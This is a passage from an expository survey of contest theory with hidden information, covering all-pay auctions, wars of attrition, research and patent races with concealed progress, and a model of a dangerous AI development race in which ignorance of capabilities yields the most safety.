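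Chen proves that private hints, by contrast, always lower total effort in this two-type model, however accurate they are. Suppose that the organiser gives each competitor a separate hint about its rival's value, which is right 65% of the time, and neither knows what the other has heard. In the same example, Chen's formulas give an average total effort of 1.14, down from 1.25, and each competitor's average profit rises from 0.25 to 0.31. A public announcement can commit both competitors to a fierce contest because each knows that the other has heard it, but private hints do not create this shared knowledge. The model suggests that reports from two governments' separate, unreliable spies would reduce effort, whereas a public assessment that the two were closely matched could increase it.

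These results assume that the two competitors' abilities are independent. Kuang, Zhao and Zheng (2018) find in *Information Design in Simultaneous All-Pay Auction Contests* that the best public message depends on how closely the competitors' types are correlated. Sorokin and Matros also cite work by Antsygina and Teteryatnikova on disclosure when the prize's value is random.

### Applying the rankings to a real contest

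These rankings depend on what the secret is about. In an all-pay auction, news about a competitor's ability and news about a prize that all the rivals want push total effort in opposite directions. A drug company's trial result may contain both kinds of news, since it may show that the company is good at research, that the disease is easier to treat than people thought, or both. The number of rivals may also be secret. Chen, Jiang and Knyazev (2016), in *On Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Stochastic Entry*, find that an organiser who wants more effort should hide this number if each extra unit of effort is harder to provide than the last, and announce it if each is easier. Their result requires all potential competitors to be equally likely to take part.

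Luck affects whether revealing competitors' abilities raises or lowers total effort, and by how much. Revealing independent abilities can cut effort substantially if even a tiny lead guarantees victory. When a lead only improves the odds of winning, the effect may be too small to matter, and its direction depends on whether strong competitors are common. Estimating how decisive a lead is may therefore be more useful than finding out exactly what the competitors know.

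The answer also depends on whether "effort" means work done or resources used up. In the lottery contest with costs of 1 or 3, competitors who do not know their own costs produce the least effort, 0.25 in total. They also use up the most resources, because high-cost competitors work as hard as low-cost ones. Their combined costs average 50% of the prize's value, compared with 44% when information is private or public. Ignorance would therefore rank last both for an organiser who wants more research done and for a taxpayer who wants less money spent on lobbying. In a dangerous race neither measure is enough, since competitors who try less hard may still neglect safety.

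Finally, the rankings are averages over all the matches that could occur, which suits an organiser who runs the same contest every year, but a government deciding whether to publish what it knows about one particular rival faces a single match. If it has good reason to think the two sides are closely matched and each believes the other is probably stronger, publication could intensify the race even where revealing abilities lowers effort on average.

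## Wars of attrition against a rival of unknown staying power

In the contests described so far, competitors choose their effort once. In a war of attrition, they use up resources for as long as they stay in and can quit at any moment, so each learns something about its rival by seeing that the rival has not yet quit.

### From animal displays to private values

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to explain displays, in which animals compete without physical contact and the one that continues longer wins. Suppose two animals both value a territory at 1, and each loses 1 for every unit of time it spends displaying. Both animals choose at random when to quit, just as bidders randomise their bids in the all-pay auction with public values. Maynard Smith concluded that persistence should vary widely and follow a negative exponential distribution, which means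 that an animal is equally likely to quit in the next moment however long the display has lasted.

An animal is indifferent between staying and quitting when the chance that its rival quits in the next moment, multiplied by the territory's value, equals what the animal loses by waiting through that moment. Here, each animal must therefore plan an average wait of 1. The display ends when either animal quits, after 0.5 on average. Each loses 0.5 on average by waiting, so together they lose 1, the territory's whole value. In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) call this result "rather unsatisfactory", because the animals would do just as well never to compete.

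The difficulty disappears if animals differ in how much they value the prize and each knows only its own value. Each animal then has a definite time at which it will quit and, as in the all-pay auction, no longer needs to randomise. Bishop, Cannings and Maynard Smith studied this version in 1978, and Riley soon afterwards.

### How long to wait

Suppose two ferry companies serve a route with enough passengers for only one. While both stay, each loses 1 per unit of time. Each company values having the route to itself at some amount between 0 and 1. Every amount is equally likely, and only the company knows its own value. Let T(v) be the time at which a company with value v quits, and suppose companies with higher values wait longer.

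When a company with value v is about to quit, every rival with a value below v has already gone, so a remaining rival's value lies somewhere between v and 1. The chance that it lies in the narrow band from v to v + dv is dv/(1 − v). A rival in that band quits within the next T′(v)dv units of time, which is also what it costs to wait for it. The company should quit when this cost equals the chance that the rival quits, multiplied by v:

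T′(v)dv = v · dv/(1 − v)

Since a company with a value of 0 quits at once, adding up these steps gives T(v) = −v − ln(1 − v). A company with a value of 0.5 waits 0.19, and one with a value of 0.9 waits 1.40. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, derive the rule for other distributions and show that the wait grows without limit as the value approaches its maximum.

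A company with a value of 0.9 is thus prepared to lose more than the route is worth to it. This is rational because it can't recover past losses by leaving, so the only cost that matters to its decision is that of staying a moment longer. It seldom loses that much, since nine rivals in ten quit earlier, and its average loss is about 0.41.

A competitor with the same value spends the same amount, v²/2, in the all-pay auction, so total cost averages 1/3 in both contests. In the war of attrition, the fight lasts 1/6 on average and both sides pay for it.

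The two contests have the same average cost because the competitor with the higher value always wins both. If a competitor's value v rises slightly, its average profit rises by the increase times its chance of winning, which is v in either contest. Adding up these rises from a value of 0, where profit is zero, gives an average profit of v²/2. Average winnings are the value times the chance of winning, or v², so the average cost is v² − v²/2 = v²/2.

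This equality requires the competitors' values to be independent. Krishna and Morgan show that if their information is positively correlated, though not too strongly, competitors spend at least as much in a war of attrition as in an all-pay auction. The correlation makes a strong competitor more likely to face a strong rival, and in a war of attrition its spending depends on how long that rival holds out.

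### Learning from a rival's persistence

Before the ferry companies start competing, each expects its rival's value to be 0.5 on average. If the rival is still competing at time 0.19, its value must be above 0.5 and averages 0.75. If it is still competing at time 1.40, its value must be above 0.9. Each company's chance of winning therefore falls the longer its rival stays. A company with a value of 0.9 starts with a 90% chance, which drops to 80% if the rival is still competing at time 0.19 and to 50% if it is still competing at time 0.81.

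The company still stays in because it compares the cost of waiting another moment with the chance that the rival quits in that moment. At time 0.19, rivals are quitting at a rate of 2 per unit of time, so waiting another 0.01 costs 0.01 and gives a 2% chance of winning 0.9, worth 0.018 on average. The rate falls as weaker rivals drop out, and by time 1.40 it is only 1.11, too low for this company to keep waiting. A company that values winning at 0.5 reaches that point at time 0.19, although both companies have seen the same evidence by then.

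Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, model a market with two firms, each of which knows its own costs but not its rival's. The longer both firms stay, the lower each expects its rival's costs to be. Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, adapts their model to markets with more firms and applies it to American cinemas as demand declined. In these models a rival's exit is always good news for the firm that stays, whereas in a research race it may also suggest that the project is hopeless.

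### Who gives way

The companies might still fight even if their values were public. In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) show that a war of attrition with public information can have many equilibria. In some, one side leaves at once because it expects the other to stay, and the side that leaves can be either the weaker or the stronger. In others, both sides fight and quit at random times.

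Oddly, the company that values the route less usually wins the random fights, if neither leaves at the very start. Suppose one company values the route at 1 and the other at 0.5. To keep the stronger company willing to wait, the weaker must quit at a rate of 1 per unit of time. To keep the weaker company willing to wait for its smaller prize, the stronger must quit at a rate of 2. The weaker company therefore wins two fights in three. On average, the companies together lose 0.67 while fighting, and each makes zero profit once the value of the route is counted.

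Private information does not remove this multiplicity. Nalebuff and Riley prove that many unequal equilibria exist even when both sides' values come from the same distribution. The competitors need only some visible difference, such as age or colour, on which to base their expectations. If older animals hold out longer than younger ones that value the prize equally, younger animals do best to quit early, which makes it worthwhile for the older ones to hold out.

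*Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) gives formulas for these equilibria when values are evenly spread. In one of them, an aggressive company with a value of 0.5 waits 0.50, while a timid one with the same value waits 0.03. The aggressive side wins 83% of the time, and total cost averages 0.20 instead of 0.33. A convention about who gives way can therefore save both sides money, though the prize often goes to the side that values it less.

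### Rivals who may never quit

Nalebuff and Riley also show that a war of attrition has only one equilibrium when there is a small chance of meeting a rival that never quits. Their example is an animal that becomes enraged and fights to the death. A sensible rival may also stay forever. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, some firms have such low costs that they would never gain by leaving.

If a rival is ordinary with probability q and stubborn otherwise, the steps used for the ferry companies give ordinary competitors a waiting time of −v − ln(1 − qv)/q.

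| Chance that a rival never quits | Wait at value 0.5 | Wait at value 0.9 | Wait at value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 1.40 | no limit |
| 1% | 0.19 | 1.34 | 3.65 |
| 5% | 0.18 | 1.13 | 2.15 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.69 | 1.01 |

The possibility that a rival will never quit hardly affects weak competitors, who leave before it matters much, but it makes strong competitors quit sooner. If 5% of rivals never quit, a company that values the prize at 0.9 and has waited 1.13 units of time should believe there is a 34% chance that its rival is one of them. After 2.15 units, it would be certain of this.

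No ordinary competitor waits past the time when the rival's strongest ordinary type quits, because any rival still competing after that must be stubborn. The strongest ordinary competitors on both sides must therefore quit at the same moment, and only one equilibrium meets this condition. When both sides have the same distribution of values, that equilibrium is symmetric, and visible but irrelevant differences no longer decide who gives way.

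Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero argue that this solution works only if there is an upper limit to how much competitors can value the prize. But Myatt's *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (2005) derives a single equilibrium without such a limit.

When values are public, a small chance of stubbornness favours the stronger side. Suppose the companies with values of 1 and 0.5 each have a 1% chance of being stubborn. The stronger company would quit at twice the rate of the weaker if it were ordinary, so staying is more convincing evidence that it is stubborn. The weaker company would therefore be the first to face a rival that was almost certainly stubborn, so in equilibrium it leaves at the very start 90% of the time.

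A reputation for stubbornness can also affect several disputes at once. In the model of *Reputational Spillovers* (2026), a player that gives in to one opponent reveals to the others that it is not stubborn, which weakens its position against them. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study races that can end in a shared disaster, using the idea of a rival that never stops.

### When uncertainty prolongs a fight and when it ends one

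Uncertainty about a rival's value prolongs a fight between two sides that look equally strong. The ferry companies lose a combined 0.33 on average when their values are private. If their values became public and the weaker company always left at once, they would lose almost nothing. But if publication led to the equilibrium in which both fight and quit at random, their combined loss would rise to 0.41 on average.

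Morath and Münster avoid this ambiguity by studying contests partway between an all-pay auction and a war of attrition. According to Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Morath and Münster's results show that publishing values lowers total spending in these contests and raises the competitors' profits, whereas in the pure all-pay auction it leaves profits unchanged.

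When each side's value for the prize is private, a war of attrition can also end quickly if one side merely looks weaker. Myatt studies contests in which the two sides' values come from different distributions and there is a small chance that a side is stubborn. As this chance shrinks towards zero, the side that looks weaker almost always quits immediately, even when it values the prize more. It knows that its rival is much more likely to have a value high enough to justify a long fight. In the all-pay auction, by contrast, an underdog may try harder than a favourite with the same value.

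This result holds only if the chance of stubbornness is extremely small. Suppose the favourite's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the underdog's anywhere between 0 and 0.8. If the higher value always won, the favourite would win 60% of fights. Under Myatt's equations, the favourite wins 67% of fights between ordinary competitors when the chance of stubbornness is 1%, and 89% when it is one in a million. Myatt acknowledges that the weaker side exits quickly rather than instantly when the chance is not negligible. A reputation for weakness is a handicap, but whether it makes the weaker side quit at once depends on a probability that nobody could measure in practice.

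Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, finds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make it stronger, because very high values matter most. A company whose reserves might be enormous can therefore deter a rival better than one whose reserves are known to be slightly above average.

Competitors who are unsure of their own values fight longer. In the equal equilibrium, ferry companies would lose a total of 0.5 if they did not know what the route was worth to them, compared with 0.33 if they did. These totals are the same as in the all-pay auction. Sorokin and Winter explain that better self-knowledge makes some competitors quit earlier and others later, but the earlier exits have more effect because the fight ends as soon as one competitor quits. In their own model, where waiting risks a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, full self-knowledge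 raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to 87% when values are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

The benefit is less certain if only one side learns more about itself. Sorokin and Winter find that if the two sides start out equally well informed, a small improvement in one side's information still helps, but half as much as improving both. If one side starts out better informed than the other, a one-sided improvement can make disaster more likely.

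Higher stakes prolong fights too. In the equilibrium where both companies use the same strategy, their total loss equals, on average, the lower of their two values. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the chance that a company's value is below v falls from v to v², its average value rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and the two companies' average total loss rises from 0.33 to 0.53. Each company's average profit falls from 0.17 to 0.13, even though the route has become more valuable to both.

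## Research and patent races in which rivals' progress is hidden

Work in a research race brings competitors closer to the prize, unlike waiting in a war of attrition, so they can be ahead or behind without knowing which. A competitor may also not know whether it has a rival at all, whether the rival believes the project can succeed, or whether the rival has already given up. Some of these kinds of ignorance slow a race, while others speed it up.

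### A race in full view

The usual starting point is a race in which the players can see each other's positions. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, study two players who advance towards a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and otherwise the rival affects its behaviour only in the first stage. A player that can see it will lose has no reason to put in further effort.

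A race lasts longer when luck affects how quickly each side advances, as in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) by the same two economists. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows. The discouragement effect appears again, but it comes from differences in progress rather than ability, so a competitor can lose heart after falling behind an equally able rival, even if they started level. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues find in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can end a patent race if the firm behind cannot leap into the lead.

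Suppose two firms each need two breakthroughs to finish a product. A firm working at full pace spends 1 a year on research and makes breakthroughs at random, averaging one a year. The first to finish wins a prize worth 2.8. Firms don't discount the future, and either can quit at any time.

If both firms have made one breakthrough, the firm that makes the next one wins. That breakthrough takes half a year on average, so each firm spends an average of 0.5 for an even chance of 2.8, and its expected profit is 0.9. A firm that is one step behind also spends 0.5 on average before the next breakthrough. Half the time it makes that breakthrough itself and draws level, a position worth 0.9. Otherwise the leader wins. The trailing firm's expected profit from staying is therefore 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, so it quits, even though it would win one race in four if it stayed. The leader then finishes alone,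 with an expected profit of 1.8.

Both firms work while they are level, and only one works after that. The race lasts 1.5 years on average, and at the start each firm expects a profit of 0.4.

*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) cites work by Hörner with a different pattern, in which firms try hardest when they are far ahead, to secure their lead, or well behind, to stop the rival from pulling further ahead.

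### The same race with progress hidden

Now suppose each firm sees only its own breakthroughs and whether anyone has finished. After t years at full pace, a firm has made no breakthrough with probability e⁻ᵗ and exactly one with probability te⁻ᵗ. If nobody has finished by then, a firm without a breakthrough puts the chance that it is behind at t/(1 + t), which is 50% after one year and 75% after three.

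Suppose for now that the rival never quits and that the firm would also stay to the end. If neither has a breakthrough yet, the race will last another 1.25 years on average and cost the two firms 2.5 in total, which leaves 0.15 each. If only the rival has one, staying is worth −0.05 to the firm, as before. If p is the chance that the firm is behind, staying is worth 0.15 − 0.2p, which is positive until year 3. After two years, the firm has a two-thirds chance of being behind. It would quit if it knew it was behind, but it keeps working because it may still be level.

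A rival without a breakthrough will have doubts too, so it won't work at full pace forever. In the equilibrium that Bimpikis and colleagues describe, firms without a breakthrough work at full pace for a while, then slow down just enough to keep the chance of being behind constant at q. A firm that made its first breakthrough during this slower phase would finish at a rate of 1 a year and lose at a rate of q a year, so it would expect to gain (2.8 − 1)/(1 + q). The slower phase begins when this expected gain equals 1, the average cost of a breakthrough, which gives q = 0.8. Firms reach that point in year 4, though few races last that long, and from then on they work at 80% of full pace.

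The same steps work for other prizes, as long as firms can slow down and save money in proportion:

| Prize | Pace of firms without a breakthrough, progress hidden | Average length in years, visible | Average length in years, hidden | Total research cost, visible | Total research cost, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | full for 3 months, then 20% | 1.50 | 2.61 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | full for 1 year, then 50% | 1.50 | 1.35 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
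| 2.8 | full for 4 years, then 80% | 1.50 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3.2 | full throughout | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Hiding progress speeds up the race when the prize is 2.5 or 2.8, because firms that are behind keep working. When the prize is 2.2, it slows the race, because firms that are level soon start to fear that they are behind. When the prize is 3.2, it makes no difference, because a firm would stay in the race even if it knew it was a step behind. Secrecy never saves the firms money in these examples, and with a prize of 2.2 it eliminates almost all their profit.

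### Whether the leader would keep its secret

A firm with a breakthrough would rather reveal it in this race, whereas a competitor in the all-pay auction does better to hide its ability. With a prize of 2.8, a firm that is one step ahead has an expected payoff of 1.8 if its rival finds out and quits, but only 1.35 if the rival works on to the end. If firms could prove a breakthrough without harming themselves, every leader would do so, and each firm could infer from its rival's silence that the rival had no breakthrough. Progress therefore stays hidden only if firms cannot prove a breakthrough, or if proving it would harm them, for example by giving away how they did it.

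Revealing a breakthrough can also make a rival more likely to win. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, consider firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. Suppose development takes four years on average with the old technology, while the new one takes two years to find and then one year to develop the product. Both firms start by looking for the new technology. If one finds it, the other would win 17% of the time by continuing to look, but 20% of the time by switching to the old technology. A firm that can't see its rival's discovery doesn't know when to switch, so it either keeps looking or, after some time, moves part of its effort to the old technology.

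A firm that patents the new technology can sell its rival a licence, and both then finish sooner. But the patent also alerts the rival, which can now fall back on the old technology and so will pay less for the licence. Kim and Poggi find that firms keep their discoveries secret when the prize is large and the law strongly protects companies that were using a technology before someone else patented it. Under such a law, a larger prize can slow innovation because firms stop sharing their discoveries.

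### When to patent an invention that keeps improving

In some races, a firm already has something it could patent and must decide how long to keep improving it. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies two firms whose inventions improve in random jumps. Either firm can end the race by patenting what it has. Waiting may bring a better invention, but the rival may patent first.

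Their formulas can be applied to a race in which each firm makes an improvement every five years on average, an improvement adds 1 to the invention's value on average (small ones are more common than large ones), firms discount the future at 10% a year, the loser gets nothing, and research has no running costs. A firm with no rival would patent once its invention was worth 2, because a year's delay would then cost 0.2 in lost interest, equal to the average gain from a year's improvements. A firm with a hidden rival patents at 1.29 early in the race, when the rival has probably achieved little and would patent only after a large jump. The firm's threshold falls towards 0.67 as time passes, because it becomes more likely that any improvement at all would lead the rival to patent.

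If the firms could see each other's inventions, each would want to patent just before the other did, and knowing this, both would want to move earlier still. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that the race would end, at the latest, when the combined value of the two inventions reached twice the lowest threshold, or 1.33 in this example. Secrecy weakens this fear of pre-emption because neither firm can tell whether its rival is about to patent, so races last longer on average and firms patent better inventions.

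This result differs from that of the two-breakthrough race, in which secrecy often made the race shorter, because the firms make different decisions. In the two-breakthrough race, they choose whether to keep working, and secrecy stops a firm that is behind from quitting. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, firms always work at the same pace and choose only when to stop improving their product, and secrecy makes them less afraid to wait. A real laboratory makes both decisions, so secrecy could lead it to work harder and still release its product later.

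The longer wait under secrecy benefits the firms. When the loser's profit doesn't depend on what the winner patented, they still patent sooner than would maximize their combined profit, but secrecy brings them closer to that timing. Stronger patent rights may delay patents further. They raise the value of today's invention but also of future improvements, and Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the second effect can be larger when research is expensive compared with developing the finished invention.

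### Rivals who may not exist

A researcher with a new idea often doesn't know whether anyone else has had it. In *Potential competition in preemption games*, Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012) model two players who each get the same idea at a random, secret time. The idea gains value for a while as conditions improve, and whoever acts on it first takes everything. Neither player learns that the other exists until one of them acts.

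Suppose an idea is worth nothing until year 1, and its value then rises to a peak of 1 in year 3, following the formula 1 − (3 − t)²/4, where t is the year. A player certain of having no rival would wait for the peak. If two players both knew from the start that they had a rival, each would try to act before the other, and one would end up acting in year 1 for no profit. Economists call this loss of the prize's whole value to competition rent dissipation.

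If each player instead gets the idea after two years on average, Bobtcheff and Mariotti's method gives a result between these extremes. Nobody acts before year 1.30. Players who already have the idea then act at random times up to year 2.17, and anyone who gets it later acts immediately. A player who has the idea early expects a profit of 0.28 from acting at any time between those two dates, because the larger prize from waiting offsets the greater risk of losing it.

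A player who keeps quiet benefits from the rival's belief that there may be nobody else in the race. But this belief fades as it becomes more likely that the other player has had the idea. The pressure to act is strongest at the start of the interval, eases until its end, and then grows again. Bobtcheff and Mariotti therefore predict that patenting in a new field should first fall and then rise. Competition wastes less of the prize when a rival is less likely to have the idea already.

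### What a rival's exit reveals

In the races discussed so far, every competitor knows that the goal can be reached. When competitors are unsure of this, a rival's behaviour is also evidence about the project, so its exit reduces competition but may also suggest that the goal cannot be reached.

In *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010), two firms each receive a private signal about how promising a project is. The firms work at a fixed pace, grow more pessimistic as time passes without success, and see only whether the rival is still in the race. As long as the rival stays, a firm can assume that the rival's signal was at least good enough to justify staying. When the rival quits, the firm learns that the signal was only just good enough to have kept the rival in until then. If the firm was already close to quitting, it now follows at once and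 wishes it had left earlier, which Moscarini and Squintani call the survivor's curse. A firm can also regret quitting when its better-informed rival carries on.

If the signals were public, the less efficient firm would leave first, and the two would almost never leave together. When the signals are private, firms with quite different costs may leave together, each having stayed partly because the other did. Moscarini and Squintani suggest that near-simultaneous exits could therefore be a sign of private information. They mention the "fifth generation" computer projects that Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community started in the 1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s. That case is weak evidence for the theory because the few machines the projects produced sold poorly, which everyone could see without a rival's exit to inform them.

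Better information can make a firm less likely to win. In *Startups and Upstarts*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) study a race between an established firm and a startup that differ only in that the established firm has a more accurate signal about whether the project is feasible. Suppose both firms initially think the project has a 50% chance of being feasible, and the established firm's signal is right 90% of the time and the startup's 60%.

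An established firm with a bad signal puts the chance of feasibility at 10%. Learning the startup's signal would change that estimate only to 14% or 7%, so the firm has little reason to wait for the startup to act. A startup with a good signal starts at 60%, and learning the established firm's signal would change its estimate to 93% or 14%, so it gains a lot by staying until its rival reveals that signal. If research is worth its cost only when the chance is above 12%, an established firm with a bad signal quits at once. Its exit reveals the bad signal, and a startup with a good signal lowers its estimate to 14% and carries on alone for a while. For every other combination of signals, both firms leave at the same time, so the startup wins more often overall.

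Each firm would still gain by improving its own information. The established firm is at a disadvantage because it learns less from its rival, and Awaya and Krishna show that this disadvantage disappears if firms can't see each other quit. They offer their model as one reason why startups so often displace established firms, as happened repeatedly among makers of hard disks. But they also cite a study by Igami that attributes about 60% of the turnover between two generations of disk drives to the fact that a new product competes with what an established firm already sells.

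### Publishing failures

Researchers often hide failures as well as successes. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, show that competition can cancel the benefit of publishing failures so that others don't repeat them. In their model, several firms consider launching the same project. Launching costs money, and a firm earns something only if it launches first and the project is good. Each firm runs tests that can show the project is bad but can't prove it is good, so a firm becomes more confident the longer its tests find no problem.

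Suppose two firms are racing to launch a project that has a 50% chance of being good. A launch costs 0.7 and brings 1 if it succeeds, so launching is worthwhile only if the project has at least a 70% chance of being good. Each firm's tests would expose a bad project after 1.25 years on average. If failures are public, each firm learns from both sets of tests, so its confidence reaches 70% after 0.53 years without a failure. Both firms try to launch at that moment, since waiting longer would let the other go first.

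If failures are secret, a firm learns only from its own tests and reaches 70% after 1.06 years. From then on, it also has to consider that a rival that hasn't launched may have found a fatal flaw and kept it secret. Launching first is therefore a bad sign. This is a version of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Firms therefore test for longer and launch at random dates after 1.06 years.

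Whether failures are published or kept secret, firms launch every good project and 43% of the bad ones, and on average make no profit. Publishing failures gives them better information, which they use to launch sooner rather than to make fewer mistakes. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that someone who minds bad launches more than the firms do would prefer failures to stay secret, because launches then come later. In an earlier version of the paper, *Negative results in science* (2021), they also say that the choice between publishing and secrecy matters more as the number of competitors grows.

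The result changes if the firms follow different policies. If one publishes every failure and the other publishes none, the secretive firm learns from both firms' tests while its rival learns only from its own. The secretive firm can wait, because its rival will not be confident enough to launch before 1.06 years. By then, it has dropped more bad projects, and it makes an average profit of 0.086. Each firm would therefore like the other to publish. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring everyone to publish works best when coming second still pays reasonably well, and that regulators should first make the race less winner-take-all.

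Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, studies races in which firms can't see each other's results, exits or launches. A firm may then have lost already without knowing it, and the longer it tests, the likelier this becomes. Hiding failures makes firms more cautious when launches are public, but Bai finds that hiding launches as well strengthens the motive to pre-empt, so firms gather less information before they act. When they are fairly optimistic at the outset, they may decide at random whether to launch or give up, without doing any tests, even if tests cost nothing.

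### When an organiser should report progress

The organiser of a research contest can decide what competitors learn about each other. According to Bimpikis and colleagues, announcing that someone has made progress has two opposite effects. It discourages everyone who is behind (the competition effect), but if they are unsure whether the goal is feasible, it also encourages them by showing that at least the first stage is possible (the encouragement effect).

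If an organiser announces every success, a period without announcements is also more discouraging, because each competitor learns that its rivals have not succeeded either. Suppose a first breakthrough has a 50% chance of being possible and, if it is, each of two competitors makes it at a rate of one a year. After a year without a breakthrough, a competitor that knows only its own results puts the chance that the breakthrough is possible at 27%. One that knows its rival has failed too puts it at 12%, and is more likely to give up. Bimpikis and colleagues find that, for the same expected budget, hiding progress makes it more likely that somebody eventually finishes. Announcing progress makes successful contests finish sooner, provided the final prize is large enough to stop a competitor who is behind from quitting.

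They recommend silent periods, in which the organiser says nothing until a set date and then announces any progress. Early in a contest, when the main doubt is whether the project is feasible, silence keeps competitors from losing hope too quickly, and the later announcement brings everyone back to work if somebody has made progress. They prove that a well-timed silent period does better at this stage than continuous reporting. It also does better than complete silence if the project's feasibility is doubtful enough and the remaining work would take much longer than the first stage.

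Later in a contest, when everyone knows the goal is possible, silence gives a trailing competitor time to catch up before it learns that it was behind. Regular announcements also reassure competitors who are level. The two-breakthrough race with a prize of 2.2 lasted an average of 1.5 years with continuous reporting and 2.61 years with none. If an organiser reports every three months, both firms work at full pace between reports, and the average falls to 1.44 years. The Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, had a public leaderboard, but Bimpikis and colleagues note that most teams posted their progress only shortly before the annual prize deadlines, which created silent periods.

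*Contests for Experimentation*, by Halac, Kartik and Liu, shows that a contest often produces more innovation when the organiser hides successes and shares the prize among everyone who succeeds than when successes are public and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. If only the first success counted, hiding successes would do little good, because competitors would worry that someone had already won. Sharing the prize rewards later successes too, but it leaves less for each winner.

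## The AI race model in which ignorance is safest

The firms in the last section risked only their own time and money, but the winner of a dangerous race can also harm everyone else. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small model of such a race, with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In the model, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They call this an information hazard because the teams would be better off not knowing.

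### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ and does not depend on the other teams' capabilities. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

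A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care which team wins safely.

Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by lowering its safety level by just over 0.5. If μ is 10, corner-cutting rarely changes who wins.

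### How careful each team is

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. All n teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so its expected gain is esε/μ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en), or 1 if this is above 1.

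Now suppose that each of two teams knows only its own capability, x, and that safety rises in proportion to capability, so s = kx. Each team's score is then (1 − k)x, and the more capable team wins. Lowering safety by ε raises a team's score as much as an extra ε/(1 − k) of capability would, so its chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − k)μ). The team's gain is ekx times that increase. Its loss is ε multiplied by the chance that it would have won anyway, which is x/μ. The gain equals the loss when ek/(1 − k) = 1, so k = 1/(1 + e). With n teams, the same steps give s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

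If capabilities are public, only the two most capable teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it lets the leader win as long as es is no more than Δ. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e. The runner-up keeps its safety level low enough to stop the leader from being any more careful. When e is 1, the runner-up takes no precautions, but this does no harm because it loses.

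If e is below 1, the leader may also have to accept less safety, because the runner-up can threaten to be so reckless that it would regret winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give a reason to ignore such threats. They add luck to the race and find only one equilibrium, in which the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e as the role of luck shrinks to zero.

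### The risk of disaster

The risk of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
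| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose, so it gives up little by taking risks for a small chance of winning. A team that doesn't know its own capability might be strong, and then the risk would be unnecessary.

Ignorance is safest for any number of teams. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). Since x is at most μ and en − e + 1 is at least en, this level is at most μ/(en), which is what the team would choose if it knew nothing. With public information, a leader that is far ahead can be more careful than an ignorant team. But the average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), and it would have to be at least μ/n for the leader to be as safe on average as an ignorant team.

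### Why the ranking of private and public information changes

When e is 1, the race is equivalent to an ordinary sealed-bid auction. A team's capability corresponds to the value it places on the prize, its score to its bid, and its safety level to the profit it keeps if it wins. With private information, two teams each bid half their capability, which leaves the winner with a safety level of x/2. With public information, the leader has to match the runner-up's full capability, so its safety level is the gap between their capabilities. Both safety levels average μ/3, so the risk is 0.67 in both cases when μ is 1.

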